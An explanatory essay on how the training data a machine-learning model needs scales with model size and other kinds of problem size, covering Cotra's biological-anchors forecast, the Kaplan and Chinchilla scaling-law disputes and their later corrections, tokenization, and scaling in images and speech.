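# Does the training data an AI system needs grow in proportion to the size of the problem?

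## What the claim says and where it comes from

A machine-learning system learns from examples, called its training data, rather than from rules that people write down. To build a system that translates sentences or spots tumours in scans, engineers collect many sentences or scans, and an algorithm adjusts the system step by step until its answers improve. Someone has to find, buy or make the examples, so how fast the need for them grows with the size of the problem affects what new AI systems cost and how soon they can arrive. Some forecasters assume that data needs grow roughly in proportion to problem size, so that a problem ten times larger takes about ten times more data, and they conclude that collecting the data will stay affordable. Whether they are right depends on which kind of "larger" they mean and on the price of data, which the assumption doesn't cover.

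### Exponents and coefficients

Training adjusts the values inside a model, called parameters, to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. The number of parameters, or parameter count (N), is the usual measure of model size. A data point is one unit that the model learns from. In text, it is a token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. Elsewhere, it may be an image, a demonstration for a robot, or a completed attempt at a task. Dataset size (D) is the number of data points used in training. A data point used twice counts twice unless the count is of unique data.

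Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, used to train a model. For a standard language model with N parameters trained on D tokens, it is about 6 × N × D. Each parameter takes roughly two operations per token to make the prediction and four more to work out the adjustment. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

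Researchers usually describe the link between size and data with a power law, y = k × x^a, in which multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. Let x be the size and y the number of data points needed. Then a is the data exponent, which sets how fast the need grows, and a = 1 is exact proportion. The coefficient k sets how much data the learner needs at a given size. Here is what three exponents imply for a model that grows 100-fold in parameter count:

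| Data exponent | Data needed | Training compute | Data points per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 times more | 4,000 times more | 0.4 times as many |
| 1 | 100 times more | 10,000 times more | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times more | 100,000 times more | 10 times as many |

Differences in the exponent matter more as the problem grows. Between exponents of 0.8 and 1.5, the increase in data needed differs by a factor of 25 after 100-fold growth and about 630 after 10,000-fold growth. A difference in the coefficient has the same proportional effect at every size. If one training method needs 20 data points per parameter and another needs 2, the second always needs a tenth as much data, but both need 100 times more data for a model 100 times larger. A better algorithm or cleaner data may lower k without changing a. Over a long enough range, however, a learner with a higher exponent will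 need more data even if its coefficient is lower. A learner with k = 1 and a = 1.5 starts out needing a hundredth as much data as a learner with k = 100 and a = 1, needs the same amount once size has grown 10,000-fold, and needs more after that.

### The argument for affordable data

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. The number of data points a system needs grows about linearly with the size of the problem.
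2. This holds across domains, from text and images to molecules, games and robots.
3. The price and the quality of a data point hold steady as developers collect more.
4. So the data bill grows no faster than the problem, and developers who can pay for the computation can pay for the data.

The last step looks stronger when the data bill is compared with the compute bill. Suppose a data point costs p dollars and a single operation costs c dollars. For a model of size N trained on D data points, the data bill is p × D and the compute bill is c × 6 × N × D. The ratio of the data bill to the compute bill is therefore p / (6 × c × N), which doesn't depend on dataset size. If both prices hold steady, the data bill shrinks relative to the compute bill as models grow, whatever the exponent. A steep exponent can still make both bills enormous, but for a given model size, the prices determine which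 is larger. Falling hardware costs lower c, which raises the ratio.

That depends heavily on the assumption that price and quality stay steady. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* distinguishes three ways developers can run short of data. A shortage of quantity means they need more of the same material at the same level. A shortage of quality means they need examples of the same skills performed to a higher standard, such as expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. A shortage of coverage means they need data on skills missing from the existing dataset, such as how to operate the machines in a factory. The exponent describes quantity, so a company's token count could rise exactly in proportion to the size of its models even if the next useful tokens had to come from specialists paid by the hour.

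### Four meanings of problem size

The word "size" in the argument covers four different quantities. The makers of a towel-folding robot, for example, could give it a larger model. They could require more accuracy, such as one botched fold in a thousand instead of one in ten. They could lengthen the task, from folding a single towel to emptying the dryer, folding the whole load and putting it away. Or they could widen the variety of situations, from one towel on one table to any towel in any home.

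The x in the power law stands for a different quantity in each case. For model size it is the parameter count, for accuracy the factor by which the error must fall, for task length the number of steps or the time before the result is known, and for variety something like the number of distinct objects and rooms. Each relation has its own exponent, if it follows a power law at all, and a measurement of one is poor evidence for another. The four are easy to confuse because they often increase together. For example, a developer who wants fewer botched folds will probably also train a larger model. Plotting data against parameters will then produce a tidy line, but it will reveal little about how much data the extra accuracy required.

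It is also unclear whether writing an essay counts as one long task or a hundred short ones. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, points out that a model that has had a million tries at writing a good next sentence might produce a whole essay by repeating that step, without ever training on whole essays. If the hardest human work can be broken up this way, learning long tasks doesn't require long data points. Otherwise, each data point is a complete attempt at something that may take days.

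### Cotra's formula

The assumption has done its most influential work in a forecast of computing needs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked when developers would be able to afford the computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Most of her weight went on a comparison with the brain. She assumed that a transformative model would run on about 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her central estimate for a human brain, and from the usual ratio of computation to parameters in neural networks she put its size at around 3 × 10^14 parameters. What remained was to estimate how much training a model of that size would need:

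Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

The number of data points is K × P^α, where P is the parameter count, α is the data exponent and K is the coefficient. Each data point takes F × H computation. F is the number of operations per "subjective second", which Epoch AI, a research organisation that published a visual guide to the forecast, defines as the time a model takes to process as much data as a human can in one second. A person reading ordinary prose takes in three or four words in a second. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds a learner must act before it can tell whether its actions were good.

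Cotra works an example. Suppose someone wants a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. People need hours of play to get good at a new game, so she sets the horizon at one subjective hour, H = 3,600. She guesses that the model must be bigger than the equivalent of a bee's brain but can be smaller than a mouse's, and takes P = 3 × 10^9 and F = 10^11. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 the steps are:

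- P^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10^7, and multiplying by 1,700 gives about 6.5 × 10^10 data points.
- Each data point takes 3,600 × 10^11 = 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP.
- The product is about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Cotra rounds this to 2 × 10^25 and, at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, prices the run at $200 million. (Her printed formula has 10^11, the value of F, in the place where the parameter count belongs. Taken literally it would give about 4 × 10^26 FLOP and a bill of nearly $4 billion. Her stated result fits the correct parameter count.)

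The $200 million covers only computation. The data amount to 65 billion hours of play, or about 7.4 million years, whereas AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft agent, trained on 400,000 subjective years. Simulated games cost little to generate, so leaving out the data makes little difference here. It would matter a lot if the hours came from people, because at one dollar an hour the data would cost $65 billion, more than 300 times as much as the computation.

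With an exponent of 1 and K still at 1,700, the example would need 5.1 × 10^12 data points and about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP of computation, the latter nearly 80 times more than before. This comparison overstates the effect of the exponent, because K and α describe a single curve that has to fit the models people have already trained. Anyone who raises α must lower K to maintain that fit, and the change then matters only to the extent that the new model is larger than the old ones. Cotra notices the effect in a variant of her forecast that takes the parameter count from the information in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. Networks of that size already existed in 2020, so her uncertainty about the exponent made less difference there.

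The formula includes two of the four meanings of size, model size (through P^α) and task length (through H). It assumes that a task with a horizon a thousand times longer needs no more data points, but that each data point takes a thousand times more computation. Experiments in reinforcement learning can test this assumption. Accuracy and variety have no separate symbols. Cotra supposes that a brain-sized model with the usual amount of training per parameter will be good enough at a wide enough range of work, and any extra data this might require must be included in K.

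The horizon length troubled her more than any of the other quantities. She thought it could plausibly be anything from one subjective second to several subjective years, and split that range into short, medium and long horizons. Their median requirements were about 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP, respectively.

Part of the difficulty is that real training mixes skills with different horizons, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mix. In one of her models, a fraction q of the data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next longer horizon, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Changing the data exponent from 0.8 to 1 has a much smaller effect. Her median transformative model is about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, so on a curve that passes through GPT-3, the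 change would raise its data requirement and training compute a little over fourfold.

The framework treats computation, rather than data, as the main constraint. Karnofsky broadly endorses the forecast but lists this assumption among the reasons it could be too aggressive. Developers also have to give the model an enormous number of tries at the task that matters, and he says this may be prohibitively difficult.

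### What a different exponent does to a forecast

Less than two years later, the exponent changed. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers reported, in work known as Chinchilla after their model, that compute-optimal training of a language model, which gets the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget, requires increasing data and parameters in equal proportion as the budget grows. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, posted the result on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and suggested that it had implications for Cotra's forecast. In the short exchange that followed, the participants first drew opposite conclusions from the same number.

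Jacob Hilton, a machine-learning researcher, calculated how much the exponent matters. If transformative models will be 100,000 times larger than current ones, they will need 10,000 times more data with an exponent of 0.8 and 100,000 times more with an exponent of 1. The model is the same size in both cases, so with an exponent of 1, training takes ten times more compute than the forecast had allowed. Hilton thought this would push the date back by a few years for anyone who relied on that part of the forecast.

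Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, thought the news should bring the date forward. The researchers had found that earlier projections were wasteful, and developers could now reach any given level of performance with less compute. Chinchilla demonstrated this by outperforming DeepMind's earlier model Gopher with the same compute and a quarter of the parameters.

Both were partly right, as nostalgebraist explained. Actual timelines should shorten unless finding the data becomes a practical problem, but the timeline in Cotra's framework lengthens because she fixes the parameter count by reference to the brain. Her calculation depends on when a "sufficiently expensive model" arrives and ignores how much better the cheaper models get in the meantime. To fix this, Kokotajlo proposed lowering the estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs. Hilton still doubted that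 timelines should shorten much. He argued that a forecaster who already expects steady progress should move the date only for progress beyond what was expected, and he did not think this result came close to several years' worth. The new exponent was also not very surprising under Cotra's forecast, since according to nostalgebraist, her distribution for α was broad and already gave substantial weight to linear or faster growth.

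The implications of "data grows in proportion to model size" for a forecast therefore depend on what the forecast holds constant. With a fixed parameter count, a higher exponent raises the cost, but with fixed performance, the discovery that models had been too large for their data lowers it. The word "needs" can also mislead, because a compute-optimal exponent describes the best way to divide a budget, not the minimum amount of data required. A developer who is short of data can train a larger model on less of it and accept some wasted compute.

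The forecast as a whole put the date too late, for reasons that have little to do with the exponent. Cotra's median date was 2052, according to Epoch AI. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of its inputs with measured trends. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, had expected effective compute (the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently developers use it) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

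They had come close on spending and hardware prices. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 30% a year but which ran at about 200%. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on that part, and she had relied on a single study of image classifiers. With the measured trends, Davidson's version of the model gives a date of about 2030. Such an error compounds, so a threefold shortfall every year grows to more than 200-fold in five years, while the revised exponent made a one-time tenfold difference in Hilton's example.

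## Data and model size in language models

Researchers have measured model size more thoroughly than any other kind of "size", mostly in language models. They found that the data needed grows nearly in proportion to model size (an exponent close to 1), though not for the reason elementary statistics would suggest.

### The argument from linear regression

Linear regression predicts an outcome, such as the price of a house, as a weighted sum of known features. Suppose an analyst fits p weights to n examples, and each outcome carries random noise with variance σ². Least squares, the standard method, chooses the weights whose predictions lie closest to the observed outcomes, so it fits some of the noise along with the pattern. The noise varies in n independent directions, and p weights can follow it in p of them. The predictions therefore pick up a total squared error of σ²p, and sharing this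 among the n examples gives:

Excess error ≈ σ²p / n

Excess error is the error beyond the noise that no method could predict. With 10 weights and 1,000 examples, the excess error is 1% of the noise variance. With 100 weights, the analyst needs 10,000 examples to get the same excess error. To keep the excess error fixed, the number of examples (n) must grow in exact proportion to the number of weights (p).

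Large language models don't meet the assumptions behind this formula. It assumes that p weights are enough to capture the true pattern, so any extra weight only fits noise. No known parameter count is enough for a language model to capture every pattern, and larger models keep learning patterns that smaller ones miss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared models of many sizes trained at OpenAI and found that larger ones reached a given loss with fewer tokens, whereas the regression formula would predict that they need more.

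The formula also fails when there are no more examples than weights, because the fit can reproduce every training outcome, including the noise. Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, was trained on about one token per parameter. It still correctly answered 60% of the questions on MMLU, a broad exam-style test on which guessing scores 25%.

Part of the explanation is how engineers train these models. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of text, usually passes over the data only once, and stops long before it finds the best possible parameters for that data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) drew on theory about this kind of training, in which the error from stopping early depends on the number of examples and the smoothness of the loss but not on the number of parameters.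 The data term in their formula for the loss therefore doesn't depend on the number of parameters either. If that is right, a larger model doesn't need more data just to hold its loss steady, and any proportion between data and parameters comes from the compute budget.

### The compute-optimal rule

The formula is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to training runs. (This α describes how fast the loss falls as the model grows. Cotra used the same letter for the data exponent itself.)

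A developer with a fixed compute budget C can afford any combination with 6 × N × D = C. A bigger model shrinks the second term but leaves less data, which enlarges the third. The best compromise follows in three steps:

1. Replace D with C/(6N), so that the loss depends only on N.
2. Set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
3. Solve for D, which gives D = (βB/αA)^(1/β) × N^(α/β).

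The equation in step 2 holds at the best split, where making the model 1% larger lowers the loss by as much as the matching 1% cut in data raises it. Step 3 gives the data exponent, α/β, which equals 1 only if α = β, meaning that the two penalties shrink at the same rate. If the data penalty shrinks more slowly (β < α), data must grow faster than the model to keep this balance. A and B affect only the coefficient, and E drops out.

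Most studies report a different exponent, a, where the best model size N grows with compute C as C^a. Since C is proportional to N × D, the amount of data D must then grow as C^(1−a), so the data exponent is (1−a)/a. If a is 0.5, data and model size grow in exact proportion. With 100 times more compute, the best model is ten times larger and trained on ten times more data. Small differences in a produce larger differences in the data exponent, which is 1.22 when a is 0.45 and 0.82 when a is 0.55.

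### Two measurements that disagreed

Kaplan's team trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, which implies that data should grow as model size to the power of about 0.37. A model ten times larger would therefore need only about 2.3 times as much data. They concluded that developers should spend most of any increase in compute on larger models and stop training well before the loss levels off.

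The same work contains another exponent, 0.74, which describes how much unique data a model needs if the developer trains on it until performance stops improving, rather than how to divide a compute budget, as the 0.37 does. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on fixed subsets of their text, going over them repeatedly until performance on fresh text stopped improving. A model that goes over a small dataset too often starts to overfit, learning quirks of its training text that don't carry over to other text. To keep the resulting increase in loss within about 0.02, they estimated that the dataset should have at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens. By this rule, a model eight times larger needs about five times more text, and a model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens. Both exponents are below 1, so a forecaster who relied on either in 2020 had reason to think that data would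 grow more slowly than models.

Developers followed this advice. The largest models of the next two years had between 137 and 530 billion parameters, but nearly all trained on about 300 billion tokens or fewer.

In 2022 the DeepMind team reported on more than 400 training runs, with models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- For each of a range of model sizes, they trained four models for different lengths of time. At each level of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss. This gave an a of 0.50.
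- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and located the bottom of the resulting U-shaped curve of loss against size. This gave 0.49.
- They fitted the formula for L above to all the runs and calculated the best split from the fitted constants. This gave 0.46.

In Hoffmann and colleagues' three estimates, the compute-optimal amount of training data grows as model size raised to the power of 1.00, 1.04 and about 1.2. To check the result, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher on the MMLU benchmark. The 20-to-1 ratio became a rule of thumb in the field.

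The test shows convincingly that Gopher was too large for its data. It is weaker evidence for the exponent, because it compares only two models at one budget. A data exponent of 0.9 or 1.1, with a suitable coefficient, would have led to much the same model. The exponent comes from the smaller runs, where the best model size grew slightly more slowly at high budgets than a single power law predicts. If that trend continues, very large models will need more data than the rule implies.

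### Why the two studies disagreed

The learning rate, which sets how much each adjustment changes the parameters, turned out to account for little of the gap, though Hoffmann's team had blamed it. Their explanation was plausible because engineers usually lower the rate gradually during training. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs ended before the rate had come down.

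Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, a filtered collection of web pages, the estimates moved as follows:

| Setup, with each change added to those above unless noted | a | Data exponent | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
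|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 0.20 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.706 | 0.42 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.66 | 7 to 50 |
| Lower the learning rate over each run | 0.571 | 0.75 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate to each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 1.01 | 14 to 16 |

(The first row is lower than the 0.37 above because Kaplan's team measured an a of 0.88 and then adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for an unsuitable batch size. When Porian's team made a similar adjustment, they got 0.72.)

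Each correction removes an error that mainly affected small models. The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Ignoring this layer understates the computation by about 10% in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest, which makes small models look more efficient than they are.

The warmup is a period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan's team set it at about 1.6 billion tokens for all models. For a small model on a small budget, that was longer than an entire ideal training run, so the model needed extra tokens just to complete the warmup. This inflated the data needs of small models and made the need for data appear to grow slowly with model size.

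Batch size is the number of tokens the algorithm processes between adjustments to the model. With half a million tokens per batch, the best small models received only a few hundred adjustments during training.

After these corrections, the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changed with the compute budget, even without lowering the learning rate during training. However, Porian and colleagues worked at much smaller scales than the Chinchilla study. They also tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased the result towards that ratio, though they checked for this bias and judged it small.

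Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, independently reached part of the same explanation. They focused on embedding parameters, the table in which a model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team had left these out of N. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they can be half of the total in a model with 20 million. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate loss curves for models of the sizes that Kaplan's team had used, and counted parameters as Kaplan's team had. The simulated data gave an a of between 0.74 and 0.78, although the a in the Chinchilla formula is about 0.5. They then trained five tiny models of up to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an a of 0.49, which implies a data exponent of 1.04. Leaving out the embeddings gave an a of 0.74 for the same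 models, which implies a data exponent of 0.35.

Small-scale experiments can still give misleading exponents. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, studied networks whose units communicate through on-off pulses, a design meant to save energy. The data exponent was 0.34, 0.60 or 0.80 depending on how parameters were counted, and all three power laws fitted equally well. It also varied with the number of compute budgets in the fit. With all parameters counted, it was 1.20 for two budgets and 0.80 for four. The best ratio was about 4 tokens per parameter, well below Chinchilla's 20, which illustrates how an unusual design trained at small scale can have a similar exponent but a very different coefficient.

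Poor tuning distorts the fitted laws even more. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. No law was visible when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, a rough one appeared with 64, and an accurate one required 256. The rule for counting parameters made little difference to how well the law predicted the loss. This is compatible with the results on spiking networks, since a formula can predict the loss well under several counting rules and still give a different data exponent under each.

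The 0.74 exponent for overfitting may also be too low. In the Alignment Forum discussion of Chinchilla, nostalgebraist suspected that the long learning-rate schedule had distorted these experiments too. Runs on small datasets stop early, when the learning rate is still high, so they look worse than they should. This exaggerates the benefit of more data. Kaplan's team obtained 0.74 by dividing the rate at which loss falls with model size by the rate at which it falls with data, so overestimating the second rate would make the exponent too low. Porian's experiments concern how to split a compute budget and don't settle whether this happened.

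### How close to one

The third Chinchilla method gave a different result from the other two, which mattered because it supplied the published constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. Their ratio is 1.19, so data would have to grow noticeably faster than model size. The constants also imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, more than three times what the team used for Chinchilla.

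Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the reason. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a published chart by reading each dot's position and converting its colour into a loss. Fitting the same formula to these points gave α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, a data exponent of 0.95, and a best ratio of about 20. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, and that the resulting small numbers made it stop before finding the best fit.

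The error also explains why the original team reported an implausibly narrow range for a, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Their estimate of a is 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. Two standard errors either way correspond to a data exponent between 0.82 and 1.10, a range that includes exact proportion (an exponent of 1).

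What this means for larger models can be calculated from the two sets of constants. The table sets the results beside the projections that the Chinchilla team made with its first method:

| Parameters | Tokens, first Chinchilla method | Tokens, published constants | Tokens, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 29 billion | 23 billion |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
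| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 109 trillion | 16 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 1,690 trillion | 144 trillion |

For a model with a billion parameters, the three estimates of the training data needed are within a factor of 1.5 of each other. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the constants published in 2022 give an estimate almost 12 times as high as the refit does. Projections of future data needs that use the 2022 constants will therefore be severely overstated.

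The ratio of about 20 has held up in further checks. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model designs listed beside them. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 each time. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but not its trend, so the data exponent was unaffected. Adding or subtracting a fixed number did change the trend, because a fixed number is a much larger share of a small model than of a big one. Leaving out the embeddings has a similar effect, which fits Pearce and Song's account of Kaplan's result.

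It is harder to say whether the exponent is exactly 1. Lourie and colleagues forced α and β to be equal, which amounts to assuming exact proportion. This made little difference to the accuracy of their predictions, which were slightly better for the largest model and worse for the mid-sized ones. There is also some theoretical support for exact proportion. Porian and colleagues cite two mathematical studies of simplified learning problems that both arrive at an a of 0.5, and one of the studies includes a conjecture that this result holds much more widely. However, the conjecture is unproven, and the simplified problems are very different from a language model.

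The formula may also need changing. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which the model-size and data penalties interact instead of adding up. On one large collection of runs, its error in predicting the loss of larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, though it was barely more accurate on the most distant extrapolations. An interaction doesn't necessarily change the compute-optimal rule. If it only raises the sum of the two penalties to some power, as in Kaplan's formula for overfitting, the split of compute that minimises the sum also minimises the loss, and the data exponent is still the ratio of the two exponents inside the sum. But a better-fitting formula may yield different values for those exponents.

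For the kinds of models researchers have tested, there is good evidence that the data needed grows nearly in proportion to model size, but not that the exponent is as low as Kaplan's 0.37. The runs behind these fits are much smaller than today's largest, and within their range an exponent of 0.9 or 1.1 would be hard to tell from 1. If model size grew another 100-fold, the data needed under those two exponents would differ by a factor of 2.5.

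### Tokens, bytes and languages

The amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It may produce single characters, pieces of words, or whole phrases. The usual kind averages about 4.6 bytes of English per token, where a byte is roughly one letter. If 20 tokens per parameter is right for one tokenizer, it can't be right for another that puts twice as much text into each token, unless the number of tokens matters regardless of what they contain.

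In *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues tested whether the best amount of training data depends on how text is split into tokens. The work, done at Meta, used 988 models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters. These models read raw bytes and group them internally, so the researchers could set the average group at anything from 1 to 12 bytes without changing the parameter count. The best amount of data stayed near 60 bytes per parameter throughout. That is about 60 tokens per parameter for a tokenizer that works character by character, 13 for the usual kind, and 10 for one that merges common phrases. A further 320 models with conventional tokenizers followed the same pattern.

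The choice of tokenizer therefore changes the coefficient when data is measured in tokens, but has little effect when it is measured in bytes. The exponent stays close to 1 in both cases. Measured in bytes, data grew with model size to the power of 0.90 in the byte-grouping models and 1.00 in the conventional ones.

Even bytes are an imperfect measure of information. In separate experiments on single languages, Limisiewicz and colleagues found a best ratio of 58 bytes of training data per parameter for French, 76 for Arabic, and 96 for both Russian and Hindi. Computers store Cyrillic and Devanagari letters in two or three bytes each, so the same sentence takes about twice as many bytes in Russian as in English and 2.6 times as many in Hindi. When the researchers added a meaningless byte after each real byte of English text, the best ratio rose from 62 to 91. It would have doubled if information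 content were the only factor. Still, a dataset's size in bytes or tokens is a poor guide to how much data a model needs unless one also knows what the text is and how the tokenizer splits it.

### Facts and code

The loss averages over everything in a text, including grammar, facts, arithmetic and style. A developer usually cares more about some of these than others, and the best split between parameters and data differs among them.

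Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. They found the best split of compute between model size and training data separately for knowledge questions, such as trivia, and for computer code. Compared with the split that gives the lowest overall loss, the best split for knowledge questions used a larger model and less data, while the best split for code used a smaller model and more data.

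Knowledge questions called for more parameters than code did, even when the training text had equal shares of relevant material for each. The original text was about 58% rich in facts and only 20% code, so a model may have needed a longer run to see enough code. To test this, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from about 11% to more than 80%, and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%, at the smallest budget. The mix explained part of the difference, since more relevant text shifted the best split towards a larger model for both skills. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are also harder to compress. A model can learn the rules of a programming language once and reuse them, but knowing one politician's birthplace doesn't help with another's, so each fact takes up room of its own.

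These effects are modest. At the smallest budget, the best parameter count shifted by more than 30% depending on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. At the three largest budgets, it shifted by less, but still by more than 10%. Because compute is fixed, a model 30% larger must train on 23% less data, which lowers the ratio of tokens to parameters by about 40%. A developer who tunes the split between parameters and data on the wrong sort of text could therefore miss the best ratio by a wide margin at small budgets, and by less at larger ones.

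The best split between parameters and data for knowledge questions leaned most towards parameters at low budgets. If that split approaches the overall one as budgets rise, the data needed for knowledge questions must grow somewhat faster with model size than the data needed for text in general. The study doesn't report an exponent for this growth, and an estimate from nine budgets with noisy test scores would be imprecise.

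### Training past the compute-optimal point

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterward. A model with N parameters takes about 2 × N operations for each token it reads or writes, so a model half the size takes half as much compute per token. If millions of people will use a model, the developer may do better to train a smaller one on more tokens.

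The fitted formula shows what the exchange costs. The table lists combinations of parameters and data that would, according to the constants of the 2024 refit, reach the same loss as Chinchilla:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 billion | 0.8 trillion | 6 | 1.1 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 |
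| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 5.2 |

Halving the model raises the training compute by 30% and cuts the cost of each token in use by half. The extra training pays for itself after the model has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens. Halving it again is a much worse bargain, because the penalty for a small model now takes up most of the allowance and the data must make up the rest. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of data would be enough. (All of this assumes the same kind of text and the same model design. With better text or a better design, a smaller model can do more.)

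In the first row, doubling the model's size reduces the tokens needed by over 40% and increases training compute by 13%, although the model then takes twice as much compute to run. Near the optimum, data and parameters can substitute for each other with little extra training compute.

In practice, developers have moved toward training on much more data per parameter. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) traces this shift to Meta's LLaMA models, which Meta designed to perform as well as possible for a given running cost. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the sizes of these models and their training data. The first LLaMA with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, or 143 per parameter. Its successor of the same size trained on 2 trillion, or 286 per parameter. Llama 3, released in 2024, trained on 15 trillion tokens with 8 billion parameters, or 1,875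 per parameter, which is about 94 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Over those three generations, data grew 15-fold while model size hardly changed. In the years before Chinchilla, models had instead grown severalfold on a roughly constant amount of data. A chart of data against parameters for released models would therefore reflect what developers believed and what they wanted to save on more than how much data a model of a given size requires. Training small models on much more data raises the number of tokens per parameter, but it doesn't establish whether that number stays constant as models grow. If it stayed at 1,875, a model with a trillion parameters would need almost 1,900 trillion tokens, compared with about 20 trillion under the Chinchilla rule.

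## Data and model size in images, speech, molecules and proteins

Outside language, published data exponents run from about 0.3 to above 2. Much of this spread arises because some teams asked a different question from the Chinchilla team, and others used methods that had already given a wrong answer for text. The spread is therefore not strong evidence that the rough proportion found for text fails elsewhere.

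### The best model for a fixed dataset

Three years before Kaplan's study, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu ran experiments on translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition for *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They split each training set into random portions, each about twice as large as the one before. For each portion, they trained models of various sizes and looked for the one with the lowest error on examples kept aside for testing. The experiments took roughly 50 years of graphics processor time.

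The best model's parameter count grew more slowly than the dataset. In language models that predict whole words, it rose as dataset size to the power of 0.69 or 0.78, depending on the network design. In models that predict single characters, the power was 0.78 or 0.92, depending on the training algorithm. In image classifiers, it was 0.57. Based on earlier theory, the team expected powers between 0.5 and 1.

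These figures are exponents for how model size grows with data. Their reciprocals describe how data grows with model size, and are about 1.3 to 1.45 for words, 1.1 to 1.3 for characters and 1.75 for images. An image classifier ten times larger therefore corresponds to about 56 times more images.

The translation and speech experiments were less informative. In translation, the team shrank the models roughly in line with the dataset, so they couldn't measure a separate exponent. In speech, they tried too few model sizes for a proper fit, but a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Five times as much audio for 3.5 times as many parameters suggests an exponent of about 1.3, though from only two points.

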